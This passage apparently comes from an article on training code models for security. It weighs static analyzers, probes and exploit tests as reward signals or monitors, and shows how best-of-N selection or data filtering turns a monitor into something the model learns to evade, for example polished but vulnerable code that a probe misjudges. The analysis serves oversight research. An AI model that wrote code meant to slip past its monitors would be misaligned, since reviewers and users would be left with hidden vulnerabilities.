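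If the analyzer provides the reward and the probe serves as the monitor, training doesn't penalize the flaws the analyzer misses, and only the probe, a weak detector, is left to catch them. The probe's labels should come from confirmed exploits. If they came from CodeQL, the probe could learn to ignore the flaws CodeQL misses, and the 64 in the table would shrink.

If the probe is used in training and the analyzer is the monitor, training can push the model toward code that the probe misjudges, such as polished but vulnerable functions. The analyzer is the better monitor in one respect, because it gives reviewers a line number and a reason. It also catches a simple SQL injection however polished the surrounding code is. But it would miss calls like `sarge.run`, and neither tool is likely to detect that `delete_invoice` lacks an ownership check.

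If exploit tests supply the reward, the detector and the analyzer can both serve as checks. The assumption that training on the tests fixes half of all flaws is arbitrary, but even if it fixed none, at most 193 flaws would go unnoticed, though reviewers would have more to do. The main weakness is that the model gets no security training on flaws that nobody has written a test for. Where tests exist, this is the strongest of the four arrangements. Elsewhere, using the analyzer as the reward and a separately labeled probe as the monitor seems safer, because developers can inspect the analyzer's rules and fix the gaps they find.

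### How a monitor turns into a training signal

A monitor stays independent only if nobody uses it to choose what the model produces or learns. Prasad and colleagues used a probe to pick the best of 32 corrections, which improved their results slightly, but this kind of selection also favors outputs that the probe misjudges. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts are vulnerable programs that get a higher probe score than anything else it writes. Using the probe to pick the best of 32 attempts raises the chance of getting such a program from 2% to 48%, even though the model hasn't changed.

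The selection can also affect the model's weights. If a team deletes flagged code and the developer later trains on the code that remains, the monitor has filtered the training data. The same can happen with a closed agent when its developer trains on which changes customers accept, even if the developer doesn't know about the customer's probe.

Choosing between finished training runs by their alarm rates is a weaker form of selection than rewarding the model at every training step. McGrath criticizes the usual cycle of training, evaluating and adjusting as slow guesswork, but one critic on themanxloiner's post values it as assurance that nobody is optimizing a model's internals to look good. Picking the best of eight runs creates far fewer opportunities to select for evasion than a reward at every step, though repeating the cycle for years would add more. A team that selects code or models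 with one probe can still check its selections by running exploit tests on a random sample, as long as it doesn't use those results to select again.
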